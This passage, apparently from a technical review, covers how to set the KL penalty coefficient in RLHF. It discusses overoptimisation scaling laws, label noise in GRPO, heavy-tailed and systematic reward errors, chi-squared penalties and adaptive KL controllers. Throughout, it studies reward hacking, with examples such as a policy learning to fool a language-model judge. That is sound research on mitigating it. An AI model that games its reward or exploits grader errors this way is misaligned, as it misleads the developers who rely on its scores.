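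The KL penalty increased the proxy reward reached at a given KL, but not the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Even when β is zero, PPO slows the drift from the initial model by restraining each update relative to a recent policy. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

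If the result holds generally, β affects how far the policy ends up from its reference but not its true reward at a given distance. A team that can measure true reward during training could then drop the penalty and keep the best checkpoint. Without those measurements, it would still need β, or a fixed limit on KL, to keep the policy from moving too far.

Testing whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping requires comparing true reward at equal KL, not just final scores across coefficients. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a small positive β earned better human ratings than 0 or 2. We would expect the same result if the penalty only acted like early stopping, because after a fixed number of samples the unpenalised policy has gone past the peak in true reward and the heavily penalised one has hardly moved. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate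 Overoptimization*, which used a gold model, leaves the same ambiguity. It found that conservative ways of combining several reward models reduced overoptimisation under PPO, but eliminating it also took a small KL penalty.

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), which introduces an algorithm that learns from the difference in reward between two responses, comes closer to a counterexample. It tests KL coefficients of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger coefficients slightly improved the reward reached at a given KL but lowered the final reward by more. If that reward tracks quality, this is a partial counterexample. But the reward is probably the score that training maximised, in which case the improvement matches the one Gao and colleagues saw in their proxy reward.

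In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) varied β for PPO and for a new algorithm that builds the KL penalty into its estimates of how good each next token is. They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations, then plotted the reward model's score against KL at the end of each run. The two algorithms traced nearly the same curve, but the points were noisy and the score did not rise steadily with KL. The experiment had no gold model to measure true reward, so it cannot show whether the penalty changes true reward at a given KL.

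Their other result fits less well with the idea that KL determines quality. When they used GPT-4o mini to compare the two algorithms' responses, it preferred the new algorithm's at every coefficient on both tasks, even though the reward scores and divergences were similar. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, so the margins are uncertain. Still, two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference and the same proxy reward may differ in ways that neither number measures.

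Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why a policy's route away from its reference might matter. They argue that a policy which exploits its proxy often sits on a sharp peak of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response would change the score a lot. The score should be less sensitive to such changes when the improvement is real. In one of their runs, they trained a small model on grade-school mathematics using a language-model judge's verdicts. The gradient of the expected reward grew abruptly at about the time the policy began to fool the judge and its true reward collapsed.

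They address this by penalising the squared size of that gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. In their experiments, this did better than a KL penalty, both with reward models and on mathematics tasks. Replacing the reference during training also led to flatter regions, where the proxy was more accurate. The supporting proof assumes a normally distributed policy over continuous actions, which does not describe a language model, and it does not rule out flat regions where the proxy is wrong.

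Gao and colleagues' result still lacks a clean replication with a gold model, several coefficients and comparisons at equal KL. It concerned one algorithm and one kind of penalty, and later work suggests it should not be generalized to mean that all ways of reaching a given KL are equally good.

### Direct preference methods

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They invert the formula for the optimal policy to find the reward for which a given policy is optimal. For each response, this reward is β times the response's log-ratio to the reference, plus a constant for the prompt. Training adjusts the policy until these implied rewards agree with people's choices. The coefficient β is part of the loss, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference.

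Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, extended the earlier experiment to DPO, IPO and SLiC, three such methods that differ in the shape of the loss. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of summaries, with seven values of β. GPT-4 then judged how often each policy's summaries beat the human-written ones.

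Win rates rose and then fell as the KL grew, for all three methods. At lower values of β, the policy was often best after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest of the epoch. At a given β, IPO moved less far from the reference and overoptimised less. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and got worse almost immediately, while the largest model deteriorated less. Gao and colleagues had seen no such effect of policy size, but they had found that larger reward models are harder to exploit, and in these methods the policy is also the reward model.

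The law d(a − b·log d), where d = √KL, fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises to a single peak and then falls as √KL grows, but they don't determine the exact formula, so an estimate of the peak should be checked under both.

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no proxy to query, because its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the reference gives the first two equal probability. One rater prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the reverse. Any policy that gives those two answers equal probability minimises the DPO loss, even one that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged.

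For DPO and SLiC, the usual training statistics, loss and the accuracy of the implied reward on preference pairs, had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, which disappeared among models of the same size. Choosing β for these methods therefore also requires judging the responses.

### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxies barely beat chance, and above that more data raised the gold reward. But no simple formula could describe how a and b changed with the amount of data, so it remained unclear how large a KL budget a given dataset justifies.

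Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias propose an answer in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, they show that the best possible gain in true reward is of the order of

√min(log M, K).

Whichever is smaller, log M or K, limits the gain. Once K passes log M, extra divergence has no more information to exploit.

Their model is a selection problem. A large pool of responses has independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, which stands for how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. The reference chooses without knowing the rewards. A trained policy can use the M comparisons, and its expected gain is at most

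σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is Mroueh's bound of σ√(2K), applied to the true reward. The part with M comes from the number of responses in the data. A set of M comparisons includes at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of those suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one yields only the average reward. The policy can therefore do no better than picking the best of about 2pM responses, and the largest of m standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log m).

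The paper constructs a policy that nearly reaches this limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses once takes no more than M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random subset of s ≈ exp(K) suitable responses from that group and chooses the highest ranked. Choosing one of s responses uses at most log s nats, so the policy stays within its KL budget, and the best of s draws gains about σ√(2 log s) in reward. The comparisons rank only about √M responses instead of 2M, but the logarithm of √M is half that of M, so for large M and K the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2.

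The construction also works with noisy raters, who prefer the better response only with some probability. The policy can rank responses by the share of comparisons they won. Each response is compared many times, so the raters' errors average out as the group grows.

The model leaves out the fall in true reward seen in the gold-model experiments. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, so true reward levels off once a policy exceeds its budget. True reward falls in the experiments because real proxies give confident scores to responses their training data doesn't cover.

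The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter reference model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot arena, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, enlarging the dataset by adding prompts while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. For every proxy, they searched for the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, once with best-of-n and once with the exponential reweighting described earlier.

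They fitted straight lines relating peak gold reward to various functions of M, using ten dataset sizes in each setting. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) in seven of the ten settings. For noisy labels, they drew each preference at random, with probabilities based on the difference in gold score, which changed about a third of the labels.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M |
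|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

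The gain clearly does not grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, M, or to √M, but it is much less clear whether it follows log M or √log M. Plain log M fitted almost as well in several settings and slightly better for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but could not separate the two forms for the smallest proxy. The forms are hard to distinguish because √log M is almost linear in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The choice hardly matters in practice, since returns to data diminish very quickly under either form. Under the bare √log M law, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold across that range raises the achievable gain by only 40%.

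Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow like log M, because slower growth would miss possible gains and faster growth would risk overoptimisation. This advice rests mainly on theory, since the fits concern the peak's height and do not test its location. The best-of-n search also stopped at 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, so it would have missed any peak beyond that.

A team might use this advice to decide how fast to raise its KL budget. It would find a good budget once, for its own algorithm and dataset, and raise it in proportion to log M as the dataset grows. The advice does not give a number of nats for a training run. The natural log of 300,000 is 12.6, but the unknown p shifts the theoretical budget, and PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. The study also did not train any policies by reinforcement learning or use human preferences.

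This implies very small changes to the coefficient. If proxy reward grows as c√K and c stays the same, β should fall in proportion to 1/√log M. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would then justify lowering β by about 29%.

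## How errors in the reward bear on the choice of coefficient

Collecting more comparisons barely changes the best KL coefficient β, but the kind of error left in the reward can change it a lot. Some errors require a larger β and others a smaller one. No KL penalty gives much protection against a few kinds of error.

### Errors the policy can select

Suppose a response's proxy reward is its true reward plus an error that stays the same every time the proxy scores that response. Reward models fit this description because their weights usually stay frozen while the policy trains. The policy can then raise its score by favouring better responses or by favouring responses that the proxy overrates, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

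Write T for the true reward and P for the proxy reward. If T and the error are independent and normally distributed over the reference's responses, Gao and colleagues show that responses with a proxy reward of p have an average true reward of

E[T | P = p] = E[T] + λ·(p − E[P]), where λ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(error)).

The ratio λ is the proxy's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from the true reward. At λ = 0.25, a response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected true reward only 1 point above average. The formula also holds approximately when the errors are small and bounded, whatever their distribution.

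Gao and colleagues do not turn this formula into a coefficient. The rule that follows is an inference from it, not a published result. Let β₀ be the right coefficient for training on the true reward, so that the developers would accept another nat of divergence only for at least β₀ of extra true reward. Training on the proxy changes how often each score occurs, but not the mix of good and lucky responses at a given score. Each point of proxy reward therefore brings λ points of true reward, and the policy should maximise

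λ·E[P] − β₀·KL = λ·(E[P] − (β₀/λ)·KL).

Training on the proxy therefore requires a coefficient of β₀/λ. The proxy's variance is 1/λ times that of the true reward, so by the earlier formulas for normal rewards, the KL divergence and the gain in true reward are both λ times what training on the true reward with coefficient β₀ would give. At λ = 0.25, the coefficient is four times as large, and the KL divergence and the gain in true reward are each a quarter as large.

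The table shows an example in which the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and β₀ is 0.5.

| Training reward | β | KL (nats) | True gain | True gain minus 0.5 per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Proxy, λ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| Proxy, λ = 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy, λ = 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Leaving β at 0.5 gives the same true gain as training on the true reward, but it takes 8 nats instead of 2, and at this penalty per nat, the penalty on the extra divergence exceeds the gain. In the third row, a team fixes its KL budget at 2 nats instead of fixing the penalty per nat. Its coefficient only has to double, a factor of 1/√λ, and its true gain halves.

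The rule assumes that one point of true reward adds one point to the proxy. Some recipes already make part or all of the correction. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation scales down a noisier proxy by a factor of √λ, so the nominal coefficient should rise by a factor of 1/√λ instead of 1/λ. A reward model fitted by least squares to predict the true reward pulls its predictions towards the average, so β₀ needs no change.

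A team can check which case applies by measuring the true reward of a sample of reference responses and regressing it on the proxy reward. The team then divides β₀ by the slope. Random noise in the measurements of true reward makes the slope less precise but does not bias it, so individual human ratings can be quite noisy if there are enough of them.

Noise of this kind does not by itself justify an anchor. It only slows the rise in true reward, so if nothing else mattered, the best coefficient would be zero however unreliable the proxy was. The reason for a positive β₀ has to be something else, such as a wish to preserve abilities the reward does not measure, or errors that get worse as the policy moves away from its reference.

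### Label noise that averages out

Some errors are too random for the policy to learn which responses benefit from them. A grader might make a new random mistake each time it scores an answer. The policy then responds only to the average reward, so errors that average to zero make each update noisier but do not change the best β.

If a random fraction e of right-or-wrong labels flip, the average reward becomes 1 − e for a correct answer and e for a wrong one. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e, so a fixed β holds the policy more tightly to the reference model. With a quarter of the labels flipped, β = 0.1 has the same effect as β = 0.2 with correct labels. Restoring the intended anchor strength requires lowering the coefficient from β₀ to β₀(1 − 2e), the opposite of the adjustment for errors the policy can exploit.

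The same error rate can therefore call for a smaller or a larger β. Suppose the reference answers correctly half the time and 20% of labels are wrong. If the mistakes average out, the coefficient should be 0.6β₀. If each mislabeled response keeps its wrong label and the policy can learn which responses are mislabeled, 80% of the answers marked correct are correct, compared with 20% of those marked wrong. Moving probability from the second group to the first then yields 0.6 units of true reward per unit of proxy reward, so the coefficient should be β₀/0.6, or about 1.67β₀.

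El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, work out what flips do to GRPO. They allow false positives (wrong answers marked correct) and false negatives (correct answers marked wrong) to have different rates. The gap in average reward is then

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

They prove that, at a fixed β, noisy labels lead to a lower final success rate than clean ones, though still higher than the reference's. In the two-answer case with β = 1, GRPO settled at a success rate of 0.45. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers that to 0.28 by their formula, and reducing β to about 0.6 would bring it back to 0.45.

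They correct the reward by estimating the two error rates on examples with known answers, then replacing each reward r with (r − false-positive rate)/J. The corrected reward is right on average. They tested this on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of their runs with artificial noise.

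| Model | False positives, false negatives | J | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Noisy labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 74.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 65.7 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
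| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The correction helped in every row. In one row it beat clean labels by more than 5 points, so it probably does more than remove noise. With real reward models as graders, the largest gain was 6.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B with a grader that rejected 39% of correct answers. On programming problems, where the grader accepted 53% of wrong solutions, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

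Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the constant in this correction and leaves only the division by J. Dividing the reward by J is the same as multiplying β by J and taking larger steps. With common optimisers such as Adam, updates depend little on the overall scale of the loss, so some of the benefit may come simply from a weaker anchor. A run with uncorrected rewards and a coefficient of J·β would test this.

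The original GRPO cancels the division too, because it rescales rewards by their standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace that standard deviation with an estimate of its value under clean labels. For Qwen3-0.6B with one reward model, correcting only the rewards lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8%, while making both changes raised it to 79.1%.

### Whether noise changes the end point

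Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that noise slows learning but does not change where it ends. They model GRPO as a competition between good and bad answers to one prompt. If b is the probability of a bad answer, training changes it at a rate proportional to

−J·b²(1 − b)²/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. When J is positive, bad answers die out. At J = 0 the grader gives no information and the policy drifts. If J is negative, the grader rewards bad answers more often than good ones, and they take over.

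Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Python programming tasks and adding noise. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

The two theories disagree because the core analysis in *Rate or Fate?* leaves out the KL penalty. Any positive J then eventually drives the success rate to 1, whereas with a penalty, training stops where the shrunken reward balances the penalty, and that point depends on J. So noise that leaves J positive changes the final policy only if there is a KL penalty, at least in these models.

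The speed of learning still matters because training time is limited. With a perfect grader, the share of bad answers eventually falls as 1/t², where t is training time. If the grader sometimes rejects correct answers, that share falls only as 1/t.

Both analyses assume that mistakes are random for a given prompt. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that real annotation errors are not random in this way, and that earlier evidence of robustness came from faulty data. In one earlier study, a model trained on supposedly incorrect answers had an accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark within 5% of that of a model trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked those answers with GPT-5 Pro, symbolic comparison and manual inspection, and found that at least 16% were correct.

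They removed the correct answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. Accuracy across mathematics benchmarks was 8–10% lower than with clean data, and no better than when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Using random numbers as answer keys left the model worse than before training. With half the keys wrong, five algorithms meant to stabilise training or correct for noise did about as well as plain GRPO, and all scored more than 3% below GRPO with clean data on MATH-500.

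Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of errors made by human annotators. They took 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found that 372 needed correction. Training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones, across five base models.

An average error rate does not show how the reward differs between prompts. J is 1 where the answer key is right, but zero or negative where it is wrong, because a correct answer then earns nothing and the wrong answer in the key earns full marks. The wrong keys in the mathematics data also came from the model being trained, so they rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. These errors do not average out, and lowering β to compensate for them would make things worse. A larger β would limit the damage on prompts with wrong keys, but it would also slow learning on the others. The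 GRPO objective that Zhu and Kang give has no KL penalty, so their results do not show whether limiting the damage would have been worth the slower learning.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Relying on a KL penalty means assuming that the policy must move far from its reference model to gain much proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this assumption fails when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Their construction raises the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t. Those responses then contribute at least c to the average reward, however small c/t is.

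Suppose, for example, that the reference model's responses have an average score of zero and that a response scores above a large t with probability 1/t³. The table uses c = 10.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, reference | Probability above t, new policy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 |

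The average proxy reward rises by at least 10 in every row, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of 50 nats. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true reward is not itself heavy-tailed, the true reward hardly changes, because the policy gives almost the same responses as before.

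Raising β does not solve the problem of a heavy-tailed reward, because the formula for the optimal policy requires the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's responses, and that average is infinite at every β. A real model can write only finitely many responses, so the average is finite in practice, but β may have to be impractically large. Suppose the reference gives a certain response one time in a billion, and the proxy mistakenly scores it at 1,000 when most scores are near zero. The formula multiplies that response's probability by exp(1,000/β) before normalizing, so the response dominates unless β exceeds about 1,000/log(10⁹), or 48. If ordinary differences in quality are around one point, a coefficient of 48 prevents nearly all learning.

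Capping the reward works better. With a cap of 5, a β of about 0.24 is enough to stop that response from dominating. Right-or-wrong rewards are already capped. A cap does harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed, because rare large successes then earn no more than the cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, whose profits may depend on a few huge gains. The same problem arises for citation counts.

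Holding the KL divergence at a target does not help either. Kwa and colleagues argue that a policy under this limit can keep raising its score by making rare errors more extreme, and may give up quality elsewhere to stay within the limit.

Tests for heavy tails in two open reward models, built on Pythia 1.4B and a 7-billion-parameter Llama, found that the scores of ordinary responses looked roughly normal. A separate search looked for token sequences that would fool the larger model. A policy that gave the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, too little to justify the divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and other proxies may behave differently. Even if a proxy has heavy tails, training might never find the policies that exploit them, since those policies rely on responses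 the reference almost never gives.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward keeps growing as β falls, provided it has no upper limit. This agrees with the normal case. The result can fail if the errors are not independent. Suppose the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but its errors are much larger for middling responses than for excellent ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling responses with large positive errors, and pushing the proxy score higher stops improving the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the decline Gao and colleagues saw.

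### Systematic errors and the chi-squared penalty

Systematic errors, such as the preference for length described earlier, may be small on the reference's responses and large on those it rarely gives.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the reference's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising it leaves true reward below the reference's. From the correlation ρ alone, they derive a guarantee for any policy that gives only responses the reference could give:

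(true gain)/σ_T ≥ (1/ρ) · [(proxy gain)/σ_P − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)].

Here σ_T and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses, minus one. To push up the guaranteed gain, training should maximise the proxy reward minus √χ² times a coefficient of

σ_P·√(1 − ρ²).

A less accurate proxy needs a stronger penalty, as in the β₀/λ rule, but this coefficient doesn't require developers to choose a weight for KL divergence. It is 0.44σ_P when the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward is 0.9, and 0.87σ_P when ρ is 0.5. With independent errors, ρ² equals the reliability λ. Unlike the β₀/λ rule, the guarantee also covers errors that depend on the response in any way.

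Chi-squared suits this problem better than KL because it better reflects the harm a rare response can do. Suppose the part of the true reward that the proxy misses has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. A response that the reference gives one time in a million can then be 1,000 points worse than the proxy suggests, because such a rare error adds only 1 to the variance. If the policy gives that response 1% of the time, it loses 10 points of true reward on average. The value of √χ² is also 10, while the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, because KL depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become rather than on the ratio itself.

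Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two penalties using a gold model in place of the true reward. They tried a range of coefficients for each penalty and reported the best, taking the median of five runs.

| Penalty | True reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 0.07 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Reference policy, untrained | 16.37 | – |
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 |

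Training without a penalty caused a large loss, while training with either penalty produced a small gain. The two penalties' results differ by only 0.13, less than the spread of the KL runs. The chi-squared penalty gave more consistent results and worked over a wider range of coefficients, which may matter more than this difference to a team that cannot measure true reward often enough to tune carefully.

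For agents that act over many steps, the choice of what to compare with the reference can matter more than the choice of divergence. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could stay close to the reference in each dose and still produce very different glucose levels, because small changes accumulated. Penalising divergence between the states and actions that the policies reached improved on the reference, while penalising divergence between individual actions did not, whether with KL or chi-squared. The two approaches are equivalent for a language model that writes one response to one prompt.

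### Limiting movement or correcting the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to KL penalties more generally, because a policy that maximises a wrong proxy within a smaller region is still maximising the wrong thing. They call KL control a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without repairing the proxy.

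They change the reward instead. For each prompt, they assume that the proxy's scores may be wrong by some total amount, then look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy one could choose knowing the true scores. In practice, the method adds a bonus to responses that score well but that the policy rarely gives, which spreads probability over several strong candidates instead of concentrating it on the top-scoring one.

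They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct against a small proxy reward model and tracked the score from a separate, larger one. The larger model's score peaked 1.43 above its starting value with their method, 1.27 above with GRPO and 1.20 above with PPO. Training for the worst possible value instead of the worst regret gave a peak gain of 0.79. The method from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which regularises towards responses that resemble the reward model's training data, gave 0.96. The comparison does not include a KL penalty with a tuned coefficient. If Gao and colleagues are right that such a penalty acts like early stopping, it might not have raised the PPO or GRPO results much, because peak scores already allow for stopping at the best moment.

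*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varies the KL coefficient β for Dr. GRPO, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarises Reddit posts. Larger coefficients kept the policy closer to the reference, but none reached as high a gold reward as the paper's method, which suppresses updates where the reward model looks unreliable. The paper argues that a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves, while its method controls the direction.

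The case for the KL penalty is that it does not require anyone to know where the proxy is wrong. An inequality that Wang and colleagues prove makes this precise. Rearranged, it says that for any β,

true reward ≥ proxy reward − β·KL − (a term that depends only on β, the reference and its errors).

The first two terms on the right are the usual training objective. Raising that objective therefore raises a floor under the true reward, even if the errors are systematic. If the errors on the reference's responses are normal with a standard deviation of ν, the last term is ν²/(2β), and for a KL budget of K the floor is highest at

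β = ν/√(2K).

Larger errors in the reward call for a larger coefficient. A policy K nats from its reference can lose at most ν√(2K) to these errors, where ν is their scale. This limit puts a floor under the policy's true reward, but the floor can be lower than the reference's own true reward, so it does not rule out a decline. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the limit is infinite and there is no floor.

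Correcting the reward also requires some knowledge of its errors. Wang and colleagues let the assumed error grow with the policy's KL divergence from the reference on each prompt, because they expect the proxy reward to be less accurate further from the reference. Their method therefore still uses KL, although it has no KL penalty.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses a small KL penalty to guard against a loophole in its reward. The reward is for giving similar answers to differently worded versions of the same question, so a model could earn it by giving the same useless answer every time. The paper set β to zero where known answers made it possible to reward accuracy as well, and to 0.05 for long answers with no such check. It advises choosing β by accuracy on held-out examples, as judged by a language model. The consistency reward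 always improves as β falls, so using it to choose β would lead to no penalty at all.

### Coefficients that follow the reward's uncertainty

A proxy may be reliable on some prompts and poor on others. The β₀/λ rule then implies a separate coefficient for each prompt, or equivalently a single coefficient with each prompt's rewards multiplied by the proxy's reliability on that prompt. No published method seems to set β from reward uncertainty in this way. Several come close, by lowering uncertain rewards or by varying the penalty according to something else.

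Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much to lower an uncertain reward. They treat each response's reward as a distribution and imagine an adversary who can shift it downwards but pays β for each nat of change. The reward left after the worst such shift is

−β·log E[exp(−r/β)],

which for a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v equals

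μ − v/(2β).

A smaller β therefore loosens the anchor and also makes the method more cautious about uncertain responses. Hahami and colleagues use one coefficient for both purposes for simplicity, but note that each could have its own value.

Their formula also connects several ways of combining the scores of an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task. The adjusted reward approaches the ensemble's average score as β grows and its lowest score as β falls to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives the common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

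The normal approximation becomes inaccurate at small coefficients. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and the other two score it at −1, for a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64. At β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.18 and the approximation gives 0.28. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84 and the approximation gives −2.6, which is below every model's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five scores, its typical relative error is about 71%.

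*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) similarly subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each reward. It trains one model to predict a distribution of rewards and compares each new prediction with its predictions for recently sampled responses.

Subtracting uncertainty from the reward helps when some responses to a prompt are more uncertain than others. If they are all equally uncertain, the method subtracts the same amount from each, and the optimal policy does not change. Dividing β₀ by the prompt's reliability would still hold the policy closer to the reference in that case. Subtraction therefore does not replace a coefficient for each prompt, and a team could use both.

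The evidence for ensembles is mixed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that combining reward models cautiously helped, but in the benchmark that Wang and colleagues ran, subtracting the ensemble's variance gave a peak of 1.00, below plain GRPO. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the ensemble approach won about 6% of comparisons on the summarisation task, against 60% for the paper's own method. Reward models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, so they can agree on a score that is wrong.

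Other methods vary the KL penalty itself, but not according to how reliable the reward is. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains models to locate items on a screen, multiplies β by each response's reward divided by the maximum, so high-scoring responses face a stronger penalty. This scored 1.8% higher than the best fixed coefficient tested. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets β separately for each preference pair, based on how a small change in β affects the model's preference between the two responses.

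*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty at each token by how certain the model is of that token, so the model can explore where it is unsure and stays anchored where it is confident. On arithmetic with longer numbers than in pretraining, this did slightly better than an ordinary penalty over a wide range of settings, though the error margins were large. Uncertainty about the reward, however, would be a reason to tighten the anchor, and on an unfamiliar kind of problem the model may be unsure of its next token while the reward is also uncertain.

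## Steering the coefficient towards a target divergence

A team can choose a target KL from the reference model and let the training code adjust the coefficient β to reach it, instead of choosing β and waiting to see how far the policy moves. After each batch, the code measures the policy's KL from the reference, then raises β if the KL is above the target and lowers β if it is below. This feedback loop is a controller, like a thermostat.

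Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. Their rule is

e = (KL − target) / target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1·e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the cutoff reduces to 0.2, so β grows by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates. It would grow by the same 2% if the policy were at 60 nats. Between 4.8 and 7.2 nats, the correction is proportional to the error.

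Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in 24 tokens, with a KL target of 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones. Human labellers judged only the style, so the KL penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Each run had about 1,950 updates, so 35 updates was less than 2% of training. For summarisation, they used fixed coefficients of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

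Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces the style experiments, gives the settings in the original code. The coefficient starts at 0.15, and the target is 6 nats for both styles, although the paper gives 10 for one of them. The gain is 0.1 in the formula, but the code uses the batch size divided by 10,000. At its fastest, β therefore doubles after about 35,000 responses, whatever the batch size. RL4LMs, another training library, fixes the gain at 0.1 per update, so halving the batch size there makes β change twice as fast per response.

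### PPO's adaptive penalty

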